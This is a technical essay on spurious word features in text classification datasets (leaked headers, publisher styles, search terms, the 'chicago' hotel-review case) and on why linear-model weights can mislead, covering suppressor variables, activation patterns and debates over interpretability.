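Removing the agency's name was right but made little difference. In Verma's tests, it lowered the F1 score of a logistic regression from 0.9935 to 0.9886, and removing duplicate articles as well lowered it to 0.9814. The classifier could still identify the agency's articles by their house style.

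The collection has another leak outside the article text, in each article's subject label. Verma found that the two classes had no labels in common. The genuine articles had "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake ones had six other values. A classifier given only this field, with a vocabulary of nine tokens, reached an F1 score of 1.000. *FakeSwarm* considered the labels useless for telling fake from genuine, on the grounds that the two classes shared their categories. A developer who joined the subject to the title and body before counting words would have given every document a label that identifies its class.

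Verma also took three classifiers trained on this collection and tested them on the 1,267 short political statements in the test portion of LIAR, a dataset with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. None did better than always giving the more common label. They scored between 0.54 and 0.57 at ranking false statements above true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so their length may explain some of the failure. Still, a classifier that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better.

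### Words that came from the search

By one estimate, abusive messages make up at most 3% of tweets, so researchers often search for them instead of sampling at random. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how this affects the resulting datasets. One widely used set of 16,165 tweets came from a search for terms likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the tweets were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football.

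Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which, unlike a classifier weight, is calculated for each word separately. They divided the share of abusive tweets among those containing the word by the share in the whole dataset, then took the logarithm. In one Twitter dataset, the ten words most associated with abuse included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another, which was much closer to a random sample, the top ten were nearly all insults and swear words.

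The researchers trained fastText, a text classifier built on word representations, on the tweets they had found by searching. They then gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, and it labelled 70% of them abusive. From their own reading, the researchers estimated that at most 5% were abusive, so the classifier would have flagged at least 325 harmless tweets.

Wiegand and colleagues then measured how much these words had helped the original score. In cross-validation on the tweets found by search, fastText had an F1 score of 80.5. From the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, they picked 25 that, in their judgement, had nothing to do with it. Removing these words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered the score to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Among the search terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse and "gamergate"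 with its absence.

The same dataset also has a version of the "keith" problem. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well by learning the favourite words of these three accounts, even if their names never appear in the text. Other datasets collected by searching had different odd words. In one, "Hollywood" and "CBS" predicted abuse because of a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of the media. In a set of Facebook comments, common Arabic personal names such as "Nahid" predicted abuse.

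### The city in invented hotel reviews

The word "Chicago" is harder to classify than publishers and search terms, which are fairly easy to recognise as leaks once found. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built a dataset for detecting fake hotel reviews in which they could be sure of the labels. They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor. For the same hotels, they paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent a favourable review. They gave each worker a hotel's name and website and asked them to imagine working in its marketing department.

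To guard against some obvious leaks, the researchers chose genuine reviews similar in length to the invented ones and tested each classifier only on hotels absent from its training data. A linear support vector machine using single words classified 88.4% of reviews correctly, and adding word pairs and counts of psychologically meaningful word groups raised this to 89.8%. Three students who judged a sample of the reviews got between 53% and 62% right.

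In the better classifier, "chicago" had the largest weight for deception. "Hilton", "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" were also near the top, while "floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location" pointed to genuine reviews. Ott and colleagues suggest that people who invent a stay struggle with spatial details and write about other things instead. The weight on "chicago" puzzled people, and Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) titled their paper *Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?*. Their linear classifier, which used a larger version of the dataset with 1,600 reviews, was 86.3% accurate.

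Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, tested a classifier of this kind, a logistic regression, on other cities. Its F1 score was 0.88 on the Chicago reviews but 0.70 on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where it missed 40% of the deceptive reviews. When they trained a new classifier on the three cities, those cities' own names were among the strongest signs of deception. People who invent a hotel review like to include the name of the city, whichever city it is, often as part of the hotel's full name.

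To see whether such habits could be useful, Qu and colleagues used large language models to explain the predictive words, which produced nine descriptions, such as a tendency to name prominent places or brands. They then scored every review by the probability a language model assigned to it given each description. Adding these nine scores to the word features raised accuracy on the other cities from 74% to 78%.

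Qu and colleagues conclude that unintuitive words like "Chicago" often reflect real patterns of language. That seems right for this data, but the pattern may not hold for deception in general. In both datasets, the genuine reviews came from travellers and the deceptive ones from online workers hired to write them. A hotel owner who knows the building, or a guest with a grudge, might lie without mentioning the city. Testing that would require fake reviews from other sources.

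### Names that were in the news

DS100's *Modeling*, a chapter of an online data science textbook, builds a fake-news classifier from a few hundred articles written around the 2016 US presidential election. The first version uses only the word "vote", whose weight of −1.00 lowers the predicted probability that an article is fake from 0.52 to 0.28. A version with 15 hand-picked words gives "trump" a large positive weight, and one with all the words classifies 88% of the test articles correctly.

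The textbook warns that this last model relies on the names of the 2016 candidates and has not learned those of 2020 or 2024. The classifier would ignore new names because they would have no weight. Old names could do more harm. Donald Trump ran again in both years, and the classifier would still apply the weight it learned from 2016 coverage. The textbook didn't test later articles, so the size of the effect is unknown. Unlike "nntp", Trump's name was part of what the articles were about, but its association with the label was specific to 2016.

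### Which texts would expose which words

These words reached their datasets in different ways, so different test texts are needed to expose them:

| Origin of the word | Examples | Test texts that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that handled the text | "nntp", "posting", "host" | Texts on the same subject that never went through that software |
| A frequent writer | "keith", "caltech" | Texts that this person neither wrote nor appears in |
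| The publisher of one class | "reuters", "getty images" | Genuine and fake articles from other publishers |
| The search that found the texts | "football", "announcer" | Random texts that contain the word |
| The writers' assignment | "chicago" | Reviews of hotels elsewhere, and fake reviews by other kinds of writers |
| Events at the time | "trump" | Articles from a later year |

A random split of the original data exposes none of these words. A more careful split exposes a word only if the thing that the word depends on differs between the training and test data. When Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, the scores barely changed, because the publishers kept their house styles throughout. Training and testing on different subjects had a larger effect. For logistic regression, it lowered average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above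 genuine ones, from 0.9985 to 0.9018. Ott and colleagues tested on hotels that the classifier had never seen, which should have limited the value of any one hotel's name. This split could not expose "chicago", because all 20 hotels were in Chicago.

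## Why a weight can misstate what a word says about the label

Training fits all of a classifier's weights together, so a word's weight depends on which other words are in the vocabulary and how often they occur in the same documents as that word.

A weight is the change in score when a word occurs one more time and all other counts stay the same. Readers of a weight table tend to read it as the strength of the connection between the word and the label. The two can differ in size and even in sign, and a word with no connection to the label can have a large weight.

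### Words that always occur together

Suppose a company trains a classifier to find complaints among its messages. Most complaints come in through a web form that adds the line "acme customer care portal", and few other messages contain it, so the line is a leak. Its four tokens always occur together, so their weights affect a message's score only through their sum. If that sum is 2.0, how it is split among the four tokens depends on the penalty on large weights, not on the labels.

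L2 regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 if one token has the whole weight of 2.0 but only 1 if each of the four tokens has 0.5, so training splits the weight evenly. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, which compares ways of predicting traits from genetic markers, gives the general rule: each of k identical features gets 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone. A word with a weight of 0.8 ranks above all four tokens, although the line moves the score 2.5 times as far. If twenty other words have weights above 0.5, a printed top twenty will contain no part of the leak.

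Splitting the leak across tokens also reduces its L2 penalty. An effect of 2.0 split equally among four tokens incurs a quarter of the penalty it would on one, so the total effect can end up slightly larger than it would for a single token. The reduction is greater for longer boilerplate. Forty tokens at 0.05 each also add up to 2.0, with a fortieth of the penalty, and anyone scanning a table of weights would overlook a weight of 0.05.

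Under L1, the penalty is the same however the four tokens share the effect, because the absolute values still add up to 2.0. In practice, L1 tends to keep one token of such a group and set the others to zero. Which one it keeps can depend on tiny differences in the counts, or on the order in which the program visits the words. The table might then show "portal" at 2.0, which is easy to notice, but an analyst who removes "portal" and refits the classifier will probably find "customer" in its place. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes fast algorithms for both penalties and for mixtures of the two, known as the elastic net. A mixture can keep a group together and still set many other weights to zero.

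Checking words one at a time can miss the classifier's reliance on the line. If the analyst deletes any one of the four tokens and refits with L2, the other three rise to about 0.67 each and the scores hardly change, so each token looks dispensable. The analyst has to delete the whole line to see how much the classifier relied on it. It therefore helps to find the words that nearly always occur in the same documents as a suspicious word and add up their weights. For looser groups, such as words that reflect a news agency's habits, there is no clear place to stop adding. Even then, adding up the contributions of each line in a few documents can show that a header or footer matters.

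Social scientists have the same trouble with overlapping measurements. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses regressions that include several measures of a person's social and economic standing. If a reader takes each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that measure, no coefficient represents what the measures share, which may be the most important part. The four tokens share all their information, so none of them adds any to the other three, even though together they can decide the label.

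### How a related word can reverse a sign

The company's classifier also has weights for "late" and "delivery". In this invented set of 1,000 messages, the two words often occur together:

| Words in the message | Messages | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| "delivery" only | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| "late" only | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| both words | 100 | 64 | 64% |

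Of the 200 messages with "delivery", 74 are complaints (37%), compared with 220 of the other 800 (27.5%). A logistic regression that uses only this word gives it a weight of +0.44. Adding "late" to the model gives "late" a weight of +2.77 and changes the weight of "delivery" to −0.81. The weight of "delivery" was positive at first because half of the messages that contain it also contain "late", compared with an eighth of the rest. Both among messages with "late" and among those without it, the ones that mention delivery are less likely to be complaints.

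Both weights are correct, the first for someone who knows only that a message contains "delivery" and the second for someone who also knows whether it contains "late". An analyst who saw −0.81 and concluded that complaints seldom mention deliveries would be wrong.

The weight for "delivery" would be negative in every large sample from the same source. In the wage model in scikit-learn's documentation, by contrast, the coefficients for age and experience swapped signs from one fit to the next, and more data would settle their signs.

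The words don't need to be strongly correlated. For two features with the same standard deviation and a least-squares fit, the weight of the first is proportional to

(r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two features with the label, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If r₁ = 0.1, r₂ = 0.5 and r₁₂ = 0.3, the result is −0.055, so the first feature gets a negative weight despite its positive correlation with the label.

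Statisticians often screen for this problem with the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − r₁₂²) for two features, and many worry only when it reaches 5 or 10. Here it is 1.10. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar reversal in its own regressions, where the factor for the two predictors was also 1.10. A low factor means that the data determine the weights well, but a weight can still have the opposite sign from the word's own correlation with the label.

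A feature that has no correlation with the label can still get a non-zero weight. With r₁ = 0 and the other numbers in the formula unchanged, the weight is −0.165. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives a classic medical example. Half of the patients died in both the treated and untreated groups, so treatment on its own had no association with death. But 56% of patients of one sex died and 40% of the other, and treatment was more common in one sex. Treatment therefore gets a non-zero coefficient once the regression includes sex.

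### Words that only cancel noise

A feature that is unrelated to the label but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature is a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels of a brain recording. The first records the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

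x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains nothing about s, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and could remove the wrong tissue.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose every complaint contains the word "refund" once, and a standard footer contains both "refund" and "unsubscribe". Half of all messages are complaints, and half of the messages in each class have the footer.

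| Message | "refund" | "unsubscribe" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a complaint, no footer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not a complaint, footer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| complaint, no footer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| complaint, footer | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier labels every message correctly with weights of +1 for "refund" and −1 for "unsubscribe". It does no better than chance if it uses only "unsubscribe". If it uses only "refund", its accuracy is at most 75%, because a count of one may come from a complaint or from a footer.

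Someone reading this table would probably take "unsubscribe" as strong evidence against a complaint. They might even suspect a leak, such as newsletters ending up in one class, and delete the word. Deleting it would lower accuracy from 100% to 75% and bring no benefit.

A suppressor can still make a classifier fragile, even though it doesn't predict the label, because it works only as long as the noise keeps the same form. If the company rewrote its footer and dropped "refund" but kept "unsubscribe", a complaint with the footer would have a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and the classifier would miss it.

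"Unsubscribe" helps because "refund" has two possible sources. Among messages with exactly one "refund", the complaints are exactly those without "unsubscribe". The footer is unrelated to complaints in the whole collection, but strongly related to them once the count of "refund" is known. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and they call the association created by holding it fixed collider bias. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors in terms of collider bias instead of using earlier definitions, which, according to the paper, partly contradict each other or make sense only for linear models.

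A suppressor can also have a larger positive weight than the informative feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel, and both average 0 in the second. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the informative first channel.

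The reason is that the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding the second channel cancels part of the error in the first. The variance of x₁ + 2x₂ within a class is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, less than half that of x₁ alone, while the distance between the class averages is still 3. In the simulated data, the correlation with the label was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the combination. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation would put the informative channel first, but the other channel's scaled weight would still be more than 40% as large.

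Suppressors can easily arise in ordinary text. Long messages contain more of almost every word, so a classifier that uses raw counts might give "the" a negative weight to correct the other counts for length, even if complaints and other messages have the same average length. This would resemble a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease from blood pressure more accurately if it also uses the patient's age.

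The usual checks on a weight table don't reveal suppressors. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 channels, in which the disturbance was six times as strong as the signal. The classifiers gave large weights to an area that contained only the disturbance. Those weights were stable across datasets and would have passed a test of statistical significance.

An L1 penalty doesn't reliably remove suppressors either, because a classifier may need them to predict well. In the simulation, the correlation between the fitted weights and the true pattern of the signal was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2.

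### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the direction of the model. A classifier computes a score from the counts. They instead describe the counts in terms of the score:

counts = a × score + remainder

Here a contains one number for each word, all quantities are differences from their averages, and the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with the score gives

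Cov(counts, score) = a × Var(score)

The score is a weighted sum of the counts, so its covariance with them is Cov(x) w, where Cov(x) holds the covariances between all pairs of words and w holds the weights. Dividing by the variance of the score would change every entry by the same factor, so it is simpler to leave that step out:

a = Cov(x) w

This is the activation pattern. In the footer example, "refund" has a variance of 0.5, "unsubscribe" has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25. The calculation is then:

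"refund": 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
"unsubscribe": 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0

The pattern correctly assigns zero to both "unsubscribe" and the uninformative channel in the second example. In the 64-channel simulation, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal, whichever penalty the classifier used.

Changing the features before training is less reliable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines methods that remove correlations between features. In a model with one informative feature and one suppressor, only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence on the best classifier. After standard whitening, the suppressor's weight was still not zero.

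The pattern for a word classifier is easy to compute without building the full covariance matrix, which has 400 million entries for 20,000 words. Scoring every document and then computing the covariance between the scores and each word's count is enough. Estimating these covariances accurately is harder. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, consider the method theoretically sound but point out that small samples limit its use in brain imaging. Rare words raise the same concern. A suppressor that occurs in six documents will seldom have a pattern value of exactly zero, so it makes sense to resample the documents and check how much the value varies.

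### What the pattern leaves out

The activation pattern describes which words tend to occur in documents with high scores. It no longer shows which words produce those scores:

| Word | Weight | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | +1 | +0.25 |
| "unsubscribe" | −1 | 0 |
| "late" | +2.77 | +0.40 |
| "delivery" | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The first two rows come from the footer example and the last two from the classifier with "late" and "delivery", so only the signs can be compared between the pairs. Adding "delivery" to a message lowers the message's score, but the word's pattern value is positive because messages with "delivery" more often contain "late" too. Someone who used the pattern value to predict the effect of adding the word would get the direction wrong.

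If L1 gives "portal" all the weight among the web form's four tokens, the pattern still gives all four the same value. The pattern is useful for finding the rest of a leak, but deleting "customer" from a message wouldn't change its score, because "customer" has zero weight.

When a classifier is fit by least squares without a penalty, the pattern hardly depends on the classifier. The fit's errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so a word's covariance with the score equals its covariance with the label. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could get the same result by examining each feature separately, which for words means comparing each word's average count in the two classes. The equality isn't exact for logistic regression or for classifiers with a penalty, but covariance with the label also matched the true signal very well in their simulation.

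Covariance favours common words, so it can rank a rare leak too low. Suppose the two classes are equally large. A leaked name that occurs once in 2% of the documents of one class, and never in the other, has a covariance of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with the label. An ordinary word that occurs once in 50% of one class and 40% of the other has a covariance of 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The ordinary word ranks far higher, even though every document containing the name belongs to the same class. Dividing covariance by the standard deviations gives correlation, which favours common words less. But correlation also falls when a feature is noisy, and in the simulation it matched the signal less well than covariance did (0.87).

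It is therefore best to print the pattern, or the covariance with the label, beside the weight. A large weight with a covariance near zero suggests a suppressor, and opposite signs suggest a case like "delivery". A small weight with a large covariance often means that other words supply the same information, as with a split leak. If the weight and covariance are both large and have the same sign, the word predicts the label by itself, but it may still be a leak. For example, the pattern for "keith" in the newsgroup posts would presumably be large, because the name was associated with the atheism group.

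### How often suppressors reach the top of a table

The examples so far show that a suppressor can outrank an informative feature, but they don't show that this is common. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen cases with a weak signal and a lot of noise. For their own simulations, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used a five-minute recording from electrodes in the brain of an epilepsy patient resting with eyes closed. After cleaning, the recording had 38 usable channels and 116 one-second trials.

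The researchers assigned the trials to two invented conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to between 2 and all 38 channels in condition A, so they knew which channels contained it. The signal was 1 to 8 times as strong as the noise, which came from a real brain. They then trained a support vector machine and a second method that selects whole channels.

Both methods ranked some channels without a signal too highly, mainly when the signal was weak. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong, and they seldom appeared among the ten highest-ranked channels, which are the ones researchers usually discuss. Testing each channel separately, by contrast, produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a guide to the signal, but admit that it's hard to know whether this is true for a given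 dataset.

Their result is reassuring for recordings like theirs, but word-count data are very different. *Fast Regularization Paths via Coordinate Descent* (Hastie, 2009) gives 20,000 words and 5,000 documents as an example of a text problem. The top ten channels are more than a quarter of all 38, while the top ten words are one in 2,000 of all 20,000. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also ranked each channel by the average absolute weight of its roughly 1,000 time points, which smooths out some of the noise, whereas a word table usually ranks each word by its own weight.

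Sparsity probably makes suppressors somewhat less common in text. A suppressor works by cancelling noise it shares with another feature, and most pairs of words share little noise because most words are missing from most documents. Topic words such as "church" or "orbit" can also be very strong signals. But headers, footers and quoted passages create groups of words that almost always occur together, which is what made "unsubscribe" useful. Suppressors in text are therefore most likely to come from repeated boilerplate, which also produces many leaks.

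The simulations didn't use text, so they can't show how many of the top words in a typical table are suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) say in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that the effect is hard to estimate in practice and may vary considerably between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For text, one could insert an artificial footer into real documents at random, regardless of label, and see where its words rank in the table.

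### The dispute over whether linear models are interpretable

Many researchers treat linear models as the standard example of a model that people can understand. Wilming and colleagues, who include Haufe, attribute this view to Ribeiro and colleagues, who built LIME around small linear models, and to Cynthia Rudin. In 2019, Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Wilming and colleagues argue that linear models aren't easy to interpret, because of suppressors. In their view, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

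To test explanation methods against this standard, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the label. They trained logistic regressions on these datasets and measured how well each method ranked the associated pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME and two versions of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions get worse, stayed around 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP did moderately well. The activation pattern scored close to 1 at the highest signal strength.

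Permutation importance can fail too, which matters because many people use such tests to check other explanations. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out why, using one informative feature and one suppressor. Shuffling the suppressor increases the squared error by twice the product of its squared weight and its variance. Deleting it, by setting its weight to zero, increases the error by half as much. Both tests therefore show an increase in error whenever the suppressor's original weight is nonzero.

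In the footer example, shuffling "unsubscribe" between messages lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, and so does setting its weight to zero. Shuffling "refund" lowers accuracy to 50%. Measured by the drop in accuracy from shuffling, "unsubscribe" is half as important as "refund", even though "unsubscribe" has no association with complaints.

The tests measure something real, since the classifier needs "unsubscribe" to classify these messages correctly. But even the claim that it bases its decisions on the word is questionable. Deleting only "unsubscribe" raises a message's score by 1, which can make the classifier mistake an ordinary message for a complaint. Deleting the whole footer doesn't change the score, because the effects of its two words cancel out. Shuffling single words creates messages with half a footer, which the company would never receive.

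Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend this argument to decisions about people. A hiring model may have a large weight for a protected attribute, such as sex, because it discriminates. Or it may use the attribute to remove differences between the sexes from another feature, which makes its score less dependent on sex. A reader can't tell which from the weight alone. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about. They grant that a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate.

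Much of the disagreement comes from two different uses of "interpretable". In one sense, a linear model is interpretable because anyone can work out how it will classify any document and which edit will change the result. Suppressors don't affect that. In the other sense, a word's weight shows how the word relates to the label. Many readers make this inference without noticing, and suppressors undermine it. Wilming and colleagues accept that finding the features with a strong influence on a model may be useful for debugging, although they consider it insufficient without the data. A search for leaks is largely debugging, so the weights remain the right place to start. But it would be a mistake to decide why a word has its weight, or to delete the word, before checking the documents.

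*cc-Shapley* objects that requiring an association with the label can exclude features that are informative only in combination. For example, a classifier that counts single words and word pairs might learn that "not bad" indicates praise, even if "not" and "bad" each occur equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. Judged separately, both words would look irrelevant. A linear classifier that uses only single words can't represent this kind of combination, so the objection is stronger for word pairs and nonlinear models.

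*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the activation pattern to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a small linear model around one example, as LIME does. It then uses real training examples, giving more influence to those near that example, to turn the small model's weights into a pattern.

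Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with a label that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. The first two features each contain one of the signals plus or minus a disturbance, and the third contains only the disturbance. LIME, a version of SHAP and a gradient-based method all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did better than the other methods on a benchmark of artificial images.

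The method measures covariance with the small model's output instead of with the true label because, as Gjølbye and colleagues explain, using the label would describe the task and not the model. Using the output avoids the main weakness of the pattern for least-squares classifiers, but the method needs enough training examples that resemble the one being explained. These could be hard to find with text, where two documents on the same subject may share few words.

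### The warning from epidemiology

In epidemiology, reading every coefficient in a regression the same way is called the Table 2 fallacy. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named it after the table in which medical papers often print regression results. The table typically lists the coefficient for a treatment or exposure along with those for age, sex and other variables that the researchers included to make the comparison fair. Readers then take each number as the effect of its own variable.

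*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide from the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, explains the mistake with a regression on two variables. Suppose age affects both whether patients take a drug and whether they recover, and nothing else distorts the comparison. With age in the regression, the drug's coefficient can estimate the drug's effect. But the age coefficient leaves out the part of age's effect that works through the drug, because the regression holds drug use fixed.

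A regression adjusts every variable for all the others. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that this can be right for one variable and wrong for the next. Adjusting for a common cause removes a distortion, but adjusting for a step between cause and outcome removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a collider can create an association that wasn't there. *Reflection on modern methods* applies the same warning to machine learning and concludes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

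A weight table for text is a regression table with thousands of rows, and few of its words cause the label. A reviewer's opinion usually produces both the words and the star rating. Suppose critics like Spielberg's films and therefore often call them masterpieces. A classifier with both "spielberg" and "masterpiece" in its vocabulary puts much of the weight on "masterpiece", and the weight for "spielberg" reflects only what the other words leave unexplained. That weight could be close to zero even if critics loved every film he made. Someone who wants to know whether his films get better reviews should compare the ratings directly, or fit a model without the words that express an opinion.

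## Which correlations between words and labels count as spurious

A word can predict the label on its own, consistently across samples, even if a classifier shouldn't use it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't brighten the night, but the brightness of the night predicts the tide fairly well.

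Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers to find out what researchers mean by "spurious correlation." Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation doesn't hold on new data. The others were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does harm (80), and that a person wouldn't use it (53). Some papers included more than one objection. All four apply to the metal token that helped a classifier find pneumonia in X-rays, but for many words in a weight table, some apply and others don't.

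### A definition that covers every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broadest definition in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this assumption a competency problem. In such a task, any correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact of the dataset.

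Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word mostly occurs in favourable reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. *CausalSent* (2025) gives a similar example from the IMDB reviews, where "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a favourable label. Favourable reviews containing "love" are the majority group, in which the word predicts the right label, and unfavourable reviews containing it, perhaps by people who had wanted to love the film, are the minority group.

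Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants an accurate review classifier. But they want to measure whether a program understands language, and a program that relies on "amazing" has learned reviewers' habits instead.

To find artifacts, they compare the share of a label among the documents containing a word with the share expected if the word carried no information:

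z = (p(y|word) − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here p(y|word) is the share of documents containing the word that have label y, p0 is the expected share, and n is the number of documents containing it. If 56% of 400 documents with a word are positive, and the base rate is 50%, then z = 0.06/0.025 = 2.4. If the share is the same in 4,000 documents, z = 7.6.

A z of 2.4 would be fairly strong evidence for one word chosen in advance. But Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 28,000 words, and at a significance level of 0.01 about 280 of them would qualify by chance. They therefore divided the level by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5:

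| Documents with the word | z if 56% are positive | Smallest positive share that counts as an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.4 | 62.4% |
| 4,000 | 7.6 | 53.9% |
| 40,000 | 24 | 51.2% |

The last column shows why larger datasets have more artifacts by this test. Gardner and colleagues explain this with a model of bias. Someone collects reviews from a balanced supply, but whenever a negative review contains "amazing", they throw it back with probability r and draw another. For every 100 positive reviews with the word, 100 × (1 − r) negative ones remain, so the share of reviews with the word that are positive is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.21, the share is 56%.

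Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at 56%, but z grows with the square root of n and passes 5 at about 1,700 documents. If the collector discards only 4% of the negative reviews, the share is 51%, and it takes about 61,000 documents to detect the bias. Any bias becomes detectable with enough documents. Gardner and colleagues expect that using more annotators will help only where their habits differ. The many writers of the invented hotel reviews, for example, all had the same assignment, so "chicago" still stood out.

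The number of artifacts therefore depends on the dataset's size as well as on how carefully people collected it. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the test to about 5,000 commonsense statements, using each label's share of the whole dataset as p0. They found artifacts in 83 of 3,852 words and considered them too rare to matter. They may be right, but a dataset this small would have few detectable artifacts even if its collection had been quite biased.

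This definition can't help anyone sort the words in a weight table, because it counts everything the classifier could learn as spurious. Suppose each feature records whether a word is present, and every word occurs equally often with both labels. When a logistic regression is trained on this data, the upward and downward shifts to each word's weight cancel exactly, so all the weights stay at zero, including those of any suppressors.

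The broad definition is more useful as a first filter. *UNMASK* (2026) also counts an attribute as a spurious correlation if it shifts the probability of a label, but treats these attributes as candidates and then tests which ones the classifier relies on.

### Changing the word instead of counting it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, answered Gardner and colleagues with a toy grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

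Suppose the writers prefer pizza to sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable and 80% of those about sushi are unfavourable. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged. The label would have been the same if the word had been different, which researchers call counterfactual invariance.

The opposite can also happen. These are two invented sets of 200 sentences built with Eisenstein's grammar:

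| Ending | Label | Uneven set | Even set |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | favourable | 90 | 50 |
| was not disappointing | favourable | 10 | 50 |
| was disappointing | unfavourable | 70 | 50 |
| was not delicious | unfavourable | 30 | 50 |

In the uneven set, 30 of the 40 sentences with "not" are unfavourable, so the word correlates with the label. In the even set, "not", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur 50 times with each label, so none of them correlates with it. Yet removing "not" from a sentence still reverses its sentiment. A correlation test would find no problem with the even set and no single word that helps predict the label, although the label depends completely on these words.

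Eisenstein points out that only an exact balance removes all the correlations, and that a larger grammar needs more of these balances to hold at once. In real text, almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Identifying the harmful correlations therefore takes knowledge of the subject. For example, someone who understands film reviews knows that changing an actor's name shouldn't change a review's sentiment, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

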